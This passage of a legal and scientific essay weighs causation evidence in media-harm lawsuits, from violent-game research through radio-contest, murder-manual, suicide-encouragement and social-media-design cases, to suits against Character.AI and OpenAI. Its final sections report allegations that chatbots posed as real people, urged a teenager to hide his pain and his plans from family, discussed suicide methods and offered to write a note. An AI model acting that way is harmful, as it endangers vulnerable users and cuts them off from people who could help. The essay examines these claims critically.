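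Anderson and colleagues' meta-analysis covered more than 130,000 participants. In the experiments it included, the correlation between playing a violent game and behaving aggressively was about 0.2. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. Squaring the correlation shows that about 4 percent of the differences in people's aggressive behavior were associated with playing a violent game.

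Christopher Ferguson and John Kilburn replied in the same journal with *Much Ado About Nothing*. They objected that many of the pooled studies used outcomes with little relation to serious aggression, and many measured aggression in unstandardized ways that inflate results. They thought the selection of unpublished studies was biased. They also criticized the use of simple correlations where better-controlled estimates were available, since boys, for example, both play more violent games and get into more fights. Even with these flaws, they wrote, the final estimate was only 0.15, which they considered weak.

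In 2017 Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder reanalysed the same studies with newer methods of detecting publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results. They found substantial bias in the experiments, and once they corrected for it, the effect on aggressive behaviour became very small. The experiments that Anderson's team had rated best showed more signs of bias than the others. But the correlations in the surveys hardly changed, so publication bias can't explain all the evidence for a link.

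The noise test also gives researchers a great deal of freedom. They can score the volume, the length, the two multiplied together, the first round only, the average of all rounds, or the number of very loud blasts. The psychologist Malte Elson counted more than 150 ways of scoring the test in 130 publications. Suppose that a game has no effect, and that a researcher tries five unrelated scores, each with a 5 percent chance of producing a false positive. The chance that at least one of them will appear to show an effect is

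1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or 23 percent. Scores from a single test overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still be above 5 percent. Nobody needs to cheat for this to happen. A researcher who sincerely expects an effect may take the score that shows one to be the most sensitive.

### Longer studies and a stricter design

A laboratory effect that lasts a few minutes could be harmless, or it could build up over years of play. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression*, suspected that earlier experiments had mostly measured priming, in which a recent experience briefly brings related ideas to mind, as when someone who has just played a shooting game thinks of the word "explode". For two months, 90 adults either played the violent *Grand Theft Auto V* every day, played the peaceful *The Sims 3* every day, or played no game. A large set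 of questionnaires and behavioural tests, which also covered empathy and mental health, found no significant changes. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have detected a large effect but could easily have missed a small one. The participants were also adults, whereas California's concern was children.

Other researchers have followed young people for months or years without controlling what they play. These studies measure aggression at the start and end, because aggressive children may choose violent games. In 2018 Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull pooled 24 of these studies, with more than 17,000 participants, and looked only at physical aggression. Playing violent games predicted slightly more physical aggression later, with a standardized effect of about 0.11. The effect fell to about 0.08 when they accounted for every other factor the studies had recorded.

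In *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships*, Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059 between playing violent games and later aggression. They concluded that the research did not support a meaningful long-term link. The effect was smaller in the better-designed studies, and in the best of them it was indistinguishable from zero. It was also smaller over longer periods, though one would expect it to grow if harm accumulated.

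The two teams' estimates are fairly close, although one team presented its result as evidence that games increase aggression and the other as evidence that they do not. They disagree mainly about the association that remains after better controls. A small association could be a small effect of the games, or could come from something the studies measured badly, such as violence at home.

*The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* argues that some studies find no effect by chance, because the typical effect is not large. This is statistically correct, but it also means that a null result from a small study can hardly count against the theory that violent games increase aggression. To test the theory fairly, researchers need large samples and must decide in advance how small an effect would still matter.

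Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein came closer to this in 2019. They preregistered their study, publishing their hypotheses and method of analysis before looking at the results, so they could not choose a convenient score afterwards. They surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15 and asked the same number of parents or carers how aggressively the teenagers behaved. They used official age ratings to judge how violent each game was, where many earlier surveys had relied on the players' own opinions. With the main sources of flexibility that critics had complained about removed, they found no link between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Carers do not see everything, however, and a survey taken at a single time could not have proved causation even if it had found a link.

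### From loud noises to serious violence

Even if the estimate of 0.08 is right and games are responsible for all of it, calculating how much violent crime that would mean requires assuming that loud noises, shoving and murder differ only in degree. The aggression studies did not test that assumption.

If serious violence is the extreme end of ordinary aggression, a small effect could matter a great deal. In a simple model, aggression follows a bell curve, and serious violence begins three and a half standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the average. If half of all teenagers play violent games, a correlation of 0.08 implies that players are about 0.16 standard deviations more aggressive than non-players. About 4.2 in 10,000 players would then be beyond the threshold, compared with 2.3 in 10,000 non-players, an increase of roughly 80 percent. But if serious violence has its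 own causes, such as abuse, gangs or access to guns, the same correlation might imply no extra violence at all.

Crime records are a rough check on the first possibility. Scott Cunningham, Benjamin Engelstätter and Michael Ward compared weekly sales of violent games in the United States with reported crime and found no increase in crime and possibly a decrease. Patrick Markey, Charlotte Markey and Juliana French found that homicides tended to fall in the months after popular violent games were released. One explanation is that young men at home playing a new game are not out getting into fights. These studies therefore measure the combined effect of keeping people occupied and exposing them to violent content, and the content could do some harm that the time indoors outweighs.

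After the *Brown* decision, Scientific American's *Are Violent Video Games Corrupting Children* reported another, simpler argument from sceptics, that violent crime among juveniles was declining even as games became more violent. Taken alone, this proves little, because crime rises and falls for many reasons. But an 80 percent increase among players would be hard to reconcile with a long decline in youth violence, so the trend is reasonable evidence against the simple form of the single-scale theory, although it cannot show whether there was an increase of 1 or 2 percent.

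In 2020 the American Psychological Association narrowed the position it had taken in the 2005 resolution that Breyer relied on. It still reported a small, reliable association between violent games and aggressive outcomes such as yelling and pushing. But it said there was too little evidence to conclude that the games cause violent behaviour, and it warned against blaming them for violence. This seems a fair reading of the research, though the preregistered survey and the best longitudinal studies give some reason to doubt even the association with milder aggression.

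### What researchers still dispute

Anderson's side and Ferguson's side still disagree. Scientific American reports that Rowell Huesmann, an aggression researcher who supports Anderson, gave several reasons why doubt persists. He said that some studies had found no effect, and that many people feared for freedom of expression or had "identities or self-interests closely tied to violent video games". The last point applies to players and the industry, but researchers who have spent decades defending one answer also have an interest in it. The two sides could settle some of the disagreement by designing a large study together and committing to a single measure of aggression before it begins.

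Another dispute is whether violent games affect a few unusual players more strongly than the rest. Almost all of the research reports averages among ordinary children and students, which could miss such an effect. The parents in Paducah were making this kind of claim, since they did not need to show that *Doom* makes most boys violent. Some researchers have looked for a stronger effect among teenagers who were already aggressive or troubled, but killers are far too rare to study in this way. Even if one child in 100,000 went on to commit a school shooting, a sample of 21,000 would probably include none. The research gives little reason to think that games turned Carneal into a murderer, but it cannot rule out that they contributed.

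## When courts did hold a speaker or a design responsible

The makers of songs, role-playing games and violent video games won the lawsuits over their products' effects. But American courts have also held people and companies responsible for deaths that followed from words, and since 2021 they have allowed some claims over app design. In most of these cases, too, the court spent less time on whether the words or design caused the harm than on whether the defendant was to blame for it.

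### A radio contest

When the judges in McCollum ruled for Ozzy Osbourne, they contrasted his records with a live radio contest. KHJ, a Los Angeles rock station with nearly half of the area's teenage listeners, ran the contest in July 1970. A disc jockey known as The Real Don Steele drove around in a conspicuous red car while the station announced where he was heading. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash.

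Robert Sentner, 17, and Marsha Baime, 19, separately arrived too late at one stop and decided to follow Steele to the next. They competed to drive closest behind him, at speeds of up to 80 miles an hour. Shortly before Steele left the freeway, they heard the station announce that he was taking money to another town. One of the two teenagers forced a car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed the driver. Sentner stopped briefly to tell a policeman about the crash, then drove on, found Steele and collected a prize.

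A jury awarded the dead man's family $300,000 against Baime and the station, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict. In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975), Justice Mosk reasoned that young people on their summer holiday would predictably race for the prize. It did not matter that nobody had yet been hurt, because Steele had noticed cars following him before. The station couldn't blame the teenagers' recklessness, because its contest had created that danger. It could have entertained its listeners with a safer contest. Mosk rejected the free-speech defence in one short paragraph, writing that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act".

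Mosk also distinguished between making someone's position worse and failing to help them. The law seldom requires anyone to rescue a stranger, but people whose own acts create a risk must take ordinary care. Families suing chatbot makers allege both kinds of wrong. A company accused of failing to alert anyone can reply that it had no duty to intervene. That defence is weaker if the family says the chatbot's replies deepened the user's despair, but the family must then prove that they did.

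KHJ did not seriously dispute cause in fact. Without the contest, neither teenager would have been chasing Steele's car. In a suicide case, it is rarely so easy to tell what would have happened without the alleged cause.

### A murder manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered three people, including a disabled child. The ex-husband of one of the victims had hired him. Perry had prepared with *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual published by Paladin Enterprises. Gillman, Graber and Whittington write in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* that he hoped the killings would be the start of a business. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting murder.

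The trial judge applied the incitement test and ruled for Paladin. Perry had bought the book a year before the murders, and according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judge found nothing in it that amounted to a command to kill immediately. Osbourne had won on similar grounds.

In 1997 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed that decision. It saw the book as practical help with a crime, which the incitement test was never meant to protect. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court held that free speech is no defence to a claim of aiding and abetting when the defendant's specific purpose is to assist crime. The court stressed the book's exhaustive detail and did not think it mattered that Paladin had written for a mass audience. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reports that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to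 hear Paladin's appeal.

Paladin had made this outcome much easier by formally conceding that it intended the manual for professional killers. Its lawyers expected the First Amendment to protect the company whatever the facts were, so it also conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that the book had assisted Perry. Few publishers will concede that again, but it meant the judges did not have to decide whether Perry would have committed the murders without the manual. Paladin settled in 1999, before a jury could consider the question.

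The manual's alleged contribution was also narrow. Perry already wanted to kill for money, and the book gave him instructions. A chatbot might contribute to a death in the same way if it gave instructions to a user who had already decided to die. The claim that months of conversation made the user want to die is a different one and needs different evidence.

### Encouraging a suicide and assisting one

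The closest human comparisons with the chatbot cases are two prosecutions over private messages. In the first, William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, looked online for people considering suicide. He posed as a sympathetic young woman who was also suicidal and proposed false suicide pacts. Mark Drybrough, aged 32, died in England in 2005 after corresponding with him, and Nadia Kajouji, an 18-year-old student, died in Canada in 2008. A judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel under a state law that made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide.

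In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down part of that law. It held that the First Amendment protects advising and encouraging suicide, but that the state may punish assisting it. The court rejected prosecutors' arguments that the messages were part of a crime or incitement to one, because suicide itself was not a crime. It accepted that the state had a compelling interest in preserving life, but thought a ban on encouragement would also cover general statements of opinion with no close connection to any death. Assisting is narrower because the defendant must give a particular person something that enables the suicide, though this can consist of instructions alone.

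The court sent the case back because the trial judge had not decided whether Melchert-Dinkel had assisted anyone. The judge then found that he had assisted Drybrough by giving him instructions, and had attempted to assist Kajouji, who had not followed his suggestions. An appeals court later upheld the Drybrough conviction and reversed the Kajouji conviction.

The distinction makes sense as a limit on the state's power to punish speech, but it is a poor guide to what causes suicides. Weeks of encouragement from a trusted confidant might affect someone who is wavering far more than facts available elsewhere. In Minnesota, only providing the facts could support a conviction. California's section 401 also covers advising and encouraging, so OpenAI could raise a similar objection there.

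### Pressure on one person

Conrad Roy, aged 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17 and knew him mainly through texts and phone calls. She knew he had attempted suicide before. In the days before his death, she repeatedly pressed him to stop putting it off.

Massachusetts had no law against encouraging suicide, so prosecutors charged Michelle Carter with involuntary manslaughter, which required them to prove that her wanton or reckless conduct had caused Conrad Roy's death. Her lawyers argued that words from someone miles away could not amount to manslaughter. The state's highest court disagreed in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2016) and let the case proceed. A judge sitting without a jury convicted her in 2017, and the high court upheld the conviction in 2019.

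The trial judge convicted Carter because he found that she had told Roy by phone to resume a suicide attempt he had broken off, and had then failed to get help. Roy did resume, and Carter called neither the police nor his family. The judge did not find that the many text messages had caused the death. He thought Roy was still acting on his own decisions when he began the attempt.

This sequence is unusually good evidence of specific causation because Roy had stopped at one point. If he stopped of his own accord and went back when Carter told him to, it is reasonable to think he would otherwise have survived that night, though someone so determined might have resumed anyway. The call was not recorded, and the main evidence of what Carter said was a message she sent to a friend about two months later, which her lawyers called unreliable. In a chatbot case, the chat log would normally contain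 the equivalent words.

The Massachusetts court also rejected Carter's free-speech defence. It distinguished systematic pressure on a vulnerable person from speech such as a family's conversation with a dying relative about how to end their life. This is hard to reconcile fully with the Minnesota ruling, which protected encouraging suicide even when the speaker knew the listener was suicidal. The courts were considering different laws, and the Massachusetts judges put more weight on the coercive effect of Carter's words.

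A chatbot's replies could resemble the messages in either case, but the comparison is weaker on the question of blame. Melchert-Dinkel and Carter knew whom they were addressing and understood what they were urging, while perhaps no one at a chatbot company read the conversation. Families therefore have to show that the company should have expected its product to produce such replies, which is again an argument about design.

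### Snapchat's speed filter

Families who sue over an app's design also face Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. For years, courts dismissed most suits against social media companies under this law without examining causation.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act did not bar a negligent-design claim against Snap, the maker of Snapchat. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car ran off the road and hit a tree at more than 110 miles an hour. One of them had opened Snapchat shortly before the crash. The app had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many users believed they would get a reward for recording more than 100 miles an hour. The parents of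 two of the victims sued Snap, alleging that the company knew about this belief from news reports, a petition, earlier crashes and another lawsuit.

The trial judge dismissed the parents' claim under Section 230, but the appeals court revived it. The parents objected to Snap's combining a speedometer with a system of rewards, not to anything a user had posted, and they could have made the same claim even if nobody had ever sent the resulting picture. Snap could therefore be sued over its design like any other manufacturer.

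The judges allowed the parents to try to prove that the filter had caused the crash, but did not decide whether it had. Snap withdrew the filter a few weeks later. The parents' causal claim was simpler than a claim about depression because it concerned a single feature, a short period and behaviour that the feature allegedly rewarded directly.

### *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube*

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard a much harder claim. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as K.G.M., said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram a few years later, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers argued that features such as endless feeds, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters had made her use compulsive and had worsened her depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Snap and TikTok settled before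 the trial, leaving Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants.

Before the trial, in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl admitted, at least in part, ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation. She left specific causation to other experts and the jury. The expert she excluded, a Danish psychologist, had offered no method for reaching her conclusions, according to Bronstad (2025), in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*.

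Gary Goldfield, one of the admitted experts, reviewed five years of meta-analyses and applied the Bradford Hill criteria, nine considerations that epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. They include how strong and consistent the association is, whether the exposure comes first, and whether more exposure goes with more harm. The companies accused him of choosing convenient studies and leaving out a report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. That report had concluded that the research did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level. Goldfield replied that he had read it and disagreed.

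Kuhl left this dispute to cross-examination. California judges must exclude clearly unreliable expert opinions, but they do not choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies. Kuhl relied on an earlier case about a railway worker who had died of lymphoma. An appeals court had allowed an expert to blame diesel exhaust even though no study had reached that exact conclusion, partly because the first victims of a new hazard should not be denied a hearing while research is incomplete. This rule is reasonable for a court that has to decide a case now, and it means a judge can admit an expert's opinion on general causation while scientists are still divided over it.

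Kuhl's treatment of design and content is less convincing. Under Section 230, the companies could be liable for their features but not for what other users had posted. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist on the plaintiffs' side, could not name a study that had shown people the same posts through different features. Kuhl answered that many studies had found harm regardless of what participants were viewing, which suggested to her that the features were responsible. But if harmful posts worsened some teenagers' mood, a survey that didn't account for content would still include that effect in its average for "social media use". The experiment that Bagot was asked about would separate the effects of features and posts much better.

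At the trial, the companies argued that other causes explained K.G.M.'s illness. *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health* (Yuan, 2026) lists divorce and verbal abuse in her family, trouble at school and social struggles. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that they also pointed to signs of physical abuse in her medical records and said that her therapists had not identified social media as a cause. YouTube added that she had spent an average of about one minute a day on its short videos, the part of the site with an endless feed. That is a serious objection to the claim about that feature, although she had been using YouTube for years before the company introduced short videos in 2020.

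The jurors could attribute the harm to more than one cause. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta, they decided first whether the company had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and then whether its negligence was "a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M." California's standard instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause, so a violent home and a badly designed app could both qualify.

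After nine days of deliberation, the jury answered yes to both questions. It also found that Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and that Meta failed to warn them. Its findings against YouTube were similar. The vote was 10 to 2, with nine votes needed. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that the jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta.

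In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube appealed within days, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The companies argue that the focus on design improperly bypasses Section 230 and the First Amendment. If the appeal judges agree, they could reverse the verdict without deciding whether Instagram made K.G.M. ill.

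### What the verdict says about general causation

A jury that blames Instagram for part of one woman's illness must at least assume that Instagram can cause such an illness. But the jurors did not have to state on the verdict form how often this happens, to whom, which feature is responsible, or even which of her conditions the design had worsened. They heard five weeks of evidence from both sides, which makes their verdict more informative about causation than the rulings that dismissed the Osbourne suits. Still, it is a judgment about existing research and one person's life, and adds no new measurements. Two jurors disagreed with it, and it does not bind juries in the thousands of similar cases.

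A small general effect can also leave a great deal for the evidence about an individual to prove. Suppose that an app's design made depression 20 percent more common among heavy users. For every 100 who would have been depressed anyway, there would be 120 depressed users. The share who would otherwise have been well is

(1.2 − 1) / 1.2 ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. Knowing only that someone was a depressed heavy user, a jury could not conclude that the design had probably made the difference. The risk would have to double before the share reached one half. A jury could go further only by using evidence about the plaintiff herself, such as when her symptoms began and what she was doing on the app at the time. The calculation is a rough guide for K.G.M., who claimed that the apps had worsened her condition, because a design can worsen an illness that someone would have had anyway.

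A verdict for the companies would not have shown that social media is harmless either. The jurors could have believed that the design harms many teenagers and still blamed K.G.M.'s illness on her family life.

Other results have been mixed. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, a claim that did not depend on one user's medical history. Meta settled with the plaintiff in the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court upheld a ruling that four school districts could not sue the platforms for negligence or nuisance over pupils' mental health.

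The largest payment came from a settlement. On 26 August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. It must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total will rise to $17.1 billion if rival platforms accept similar terms, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The sum shows how much Meta would pay to avoid the risk of losing and the publicity of a trial, both of which can be large even if the science is uncertain.

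The changes to the apps may eventually be more informative. Under the settlement described in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), users under 18 will by default have a two-hour daily limit and be locked out from midnight to 6 a.m., and they will no longer see like counts. If researchers get good data from before and after the changes, they could check whether teenagers' sleep or mood improved. But several features will change at once, so it would be hard to attribute an improvement to any one of them.

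### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six cases in which a court held a speaker or designer responsible, or at least let the claim go forward. Knowledge of the danger is the only feature present or alleged in all six, and it was missing in the Dungeons & Dragons and Paducah cases. A company's knowledge of a danger affects how much it is to blame, but does not make its product any more likely to have caused a particular death.

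A live exchange with a known person is more useful for judging causation because it can show what someone said, when they said it, and how the other person responded. If the speaker gave specific instructions, researchers or jurors can also compare them with what the other person then did. If a design feature can be separated from the rest of the product, they can imagine the product without it, and sometimes the company can test that version. None of this proves causation, and six cases selected because they succeeded can't show how often similar claims fail.

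| Case | Known recipient | Live exchange | Specific instructions | Knowledge of danger | Design choice separable from any message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weirum: radio contest | No, a mass audience | Live, but one-way | Yes, where to find the prize | Yes, Steele had seen cars following him | Partly, the contest's format |
| Rice: murder manual | No | No | Yes | Yes, Paladin conceded it | No |
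| Melchert-Dinkel: false suicide pacts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carter: texts and a phone call | Yes | Yes | Yes, to resume the attempt | Yes | No |
| Lemmon: Snapchat's speed filter | No | No | No | Alleged | Yes |
| K.G.M.: Instagram and YouTube | No | No | No | Yes, the companies knew or should have known | Yes, though the companies dispute it |

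## How the chatbot lawsuits argue that the product caused the harm

A Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter over what she had told one vulnerable person, and K.G.M.'s lawyers won by blaming the design of two apps. Families suing chatbot makers combine both kinds of argument. Their lawyers quote what a chatbot wrote to one user and blame the company's design for producing those words. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and the Raines' suit against OpenAI are the clearest examples, because a judge examined the argument in detail in Garcia's case and OpenAI has answered it in the Raines' case.

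### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. Judge Conway's *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises what his mother alleged happened next. Within a couple of months he was addicted to the app. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen chatbot and felt he had fallen in love with it. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the chatbot diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, and blamed social media.

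On 23 February 2024 his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys chatbot that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to, and moments later he fatally injured himself.

The order of events fits Garcia's account, but it also fits a depression that would have begun anyway. During the five days without his phone, he may have been desperate to get back to the chatbot, or upset about the punishment and the troubles that had led to it. The therapist's opinion doesn't help either side much, because a therapist can't attribute an illness to something the patient hasn't mentioned.

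### What Judge Conway did with the song and game precedents

Character.AI asked Conway to dismiss the suit, relying on the earlier media cases. In its motion, quoted by the think tank AEI, the company argued that courts had "consistently applied the First Amendment" to reject such claims, including claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. According to the National Constitution Center, the company added in a later brief that listeners have a right to receive speech "regardless of its source".

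Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she wanted it to show that a chatbot's output is speech. The company compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the Supreme Court had protected in *Brown*. Conway thought the company had asserted this resemblance without explaining it, though she did not question *Brown* or the rulings that protected *Mortal Kombat* and Dungeons & Dragons. The Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters, dialogue and plot. Conway doubted whether a human makes any expressive choice when a language model generates a reply. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about platforms that let AI decide which posts to remove. At that stage of the case, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech.

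The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, called this plainly wrong, because speech is stringing words together. He thinks the judge could reasonably have asked who was speaking, which seems the better question. A person who asks a chatbot about politics or grief receives ideas in words, whoever is responsible for them. A ruling that this is not speech would let governments restrict far more than romantic role-play with children. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed the company's request for an immediate appeal, but Conway refused it that July, so no higher court considered the question in this case. If one had ruled for Character.AI, the suit might have ended like the McCollums', without anyone examining whether the chatbot had affected the boy.

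Judge Conway used the game cases again when she considered whether the app was a product, and this time they helped the company. She cited the Paducah, *Mortal Kombat* and Dungeons & Dragons rulings for the general rule that ideas, images and words are not products. But she also cited a Florida ruling on the Lyft app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The injured person blamed a defect in the app rather than any idea it expressed. Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's claims and listed several alleged defects, including the app's failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of reporting mechanisms and the chatbots' human mannerisms.

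### Whether the alleged defects made a difference

Taking Garcia's allegations as true, Conway wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This is still a claim about cause in fact, and it is less convincing for some defects than for others.

The app had no age check, for example, but until August 2024 it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. A check that correctly identified Sewell as 14 would therefore have let him in, unless the company had also raised the minimum age or given teenagers a different version. A reporting mechanism would have helped only if he, or someone who knew about the conversations, had used it.

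The human mannerisms seem more likely to have mattered. The chatbots stuttered, displayed the moving dots that suggest someone is typing, and often insisted they were real people. Garcia alleged that her son believed them. But a chatbot's manner is hard to separate from its words, which is why Goldman calls the line between a defective app and the ideas in it "illusory." He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois ruling on the game platform Roblox, in which the court thought that calling a game addictive was another way of saying its interactive features draw players in.

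Goldman's objection is strong for mannerisms but weaker for age limits or alerts to parents. A company could add those without changing the fiction, and a researcher could compare users who had them with users who did not. He also doubts that the government can constitutionally require age checks, but that has no bearing on whether a check would have protected anyone.

Conway was more receptive to the duty-of-care argument than the judges in the Osbourne and Paducah cases were. She found no authority for Garcia's claim that the company had a special relationship with her son, because it never had custody of him. But in Florida, anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take care to reduce it. Garcia alleged that Google had declined to release an earlier chatbot in 2021 and that its employees had warned users might "ascribe too much meaning" to such a system's words. Sheila Watters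 had nothing comparable against the manufacturer of Dungeons & Dragons.

Garcia also claimed that the company should have warned her. She alleged that if she had known the app's dangers, she would have stopped her son from using it and looked for other help. This claim depends on what a parent would have done, which is easier to judge than a teenager's state of mind. She and Sewell's father took away his phone, so they could believably have acted sooner with a warning. But he got the phone back within a week, which suggests that a warning might not have been enough.

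Conway did not discuss whether the suicide was a superseding cause, the ground on which many earlier families had lost. No jury will now hear the point argued in this case, because the parties settled in January 2026 and Garcia formally dropped the suit in October. The parties in *Montoya*, a Colorado case against Character.AI, also told their court on 6 January that they had agreed in principle to settle (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Neither agreement is evidence about causation.

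### The Raines' account of how ChatGPT contributed

"He would be here but for ChatGPT," Matthew Raine said of his son Adam, The Independent reports. His claim is close to the legal test for cause in fact. To support it, the family's lawyers allege in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* that Adam came to rely on ChatGPT, and that it then drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and encouraged him to die.

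Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. Late that autumn he started writing to it about loneliness, anxiety, and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. By March 2025, according to the lawyers, he was averaging 3.7 hours a day on it, and its memory had recorded that he called it his "primary lifeline". Reliance matters to the argument, though it is not a harm in itself, because a reply from a trusted confidant may have more effect than the same words on a web page.

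Other messages are more direct evidence of isolation. On 27 March, Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, and ChatGPT allegedly replied that it was "wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room that would reveal his plans, so that someone would try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. If the lawyers have quoted this exchange fairly, it is probably their best evidence of specific causation, because Adam had thought of a way he might be rescued and the reply discouraged him from trying it. Nobody can know whether he would have done it or whether his parents would have noticed in time, but it would have given them a better chance to intervene.

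The allegation about the information ChatGPT gave Adam resembles the murder manual case, because his family can compare that information with what he did. The lawyers say that ChatGPT answered his increasingly specific questions and that he died by a method it had discussed with him.

The lawsuits also allege that the chatbot encouraged suicide. When Adam wrote that he didn't want his parents to blame themselves, ChatGPT allegedly answered that he did not owe them his survival and offered to help him write a suicide note. In their last conversation, it allegedly treated his wish to die as understandable. Two of the quoted replies mention August as the time he had planned to die, but he died on 11 April. Something may have brought the date forward by almost four months, and a jury would want to know whether the final week's conversations contributed.

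### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's full chat history shows that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal (2025). Its lawyers say Adam told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that he had repeatedly asked people for help and they had ignored him. According to ccstartup, OpenAI also claims that he said a new depression medication had made his suicidal thinking worse, and that he found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform.

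The family's own lawyers confirm part of this by quoting a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, so ChatGPT can't have started those thoughts. But many people think about suicide and never act on it, so this doesn't explain why he died at 16, after about five years of such thoughts. The lawyers date four earlier attempts to March and April 2025, after he had begun discussing methods with ChatGPT, which would suggest that the change from thought to action came late. However, he told ChatGPT in early March that he had prepared to act many times and stopped each time. If some of those occasions came before his conversations about suicide, the change was less abrupt than the lawyers suggest.

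Medication and the chatbot could both have contributed to the death, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. Medical records could at least show whether he started the drug before or after his messages became more desperate.

The claim that he found the same information elsewhere is a stronger objection, but it applies to only one part of the family's account. If he would have learned the same facts from a search engine, getting them from ChatGPT made no difference. A search engine would not have advised him to hide his pain from his mother, though another chatbot might have.

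OpenAI's remaining defence is misuse. In a passage quoted by Futurism, its lawyers argue that if anything caused the harm, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the product. They say he broke the company's rules by discussing suicide and tried to get around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The misuse defence may affect who should pay, but it has little bearing on whether the conversations harmed him, because a teenager can break a rule and still be hurt by what follows. The defence is also awkward for OpenAI because the company has published its own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal intent.

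### How both sides read the same chat log

OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had published "selective portions" of the chats without the context they needed. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. By December the Raines had decided to keep only part of them sealed. Neither side disputes that the conversations took place, but they disagree about what the messages show.

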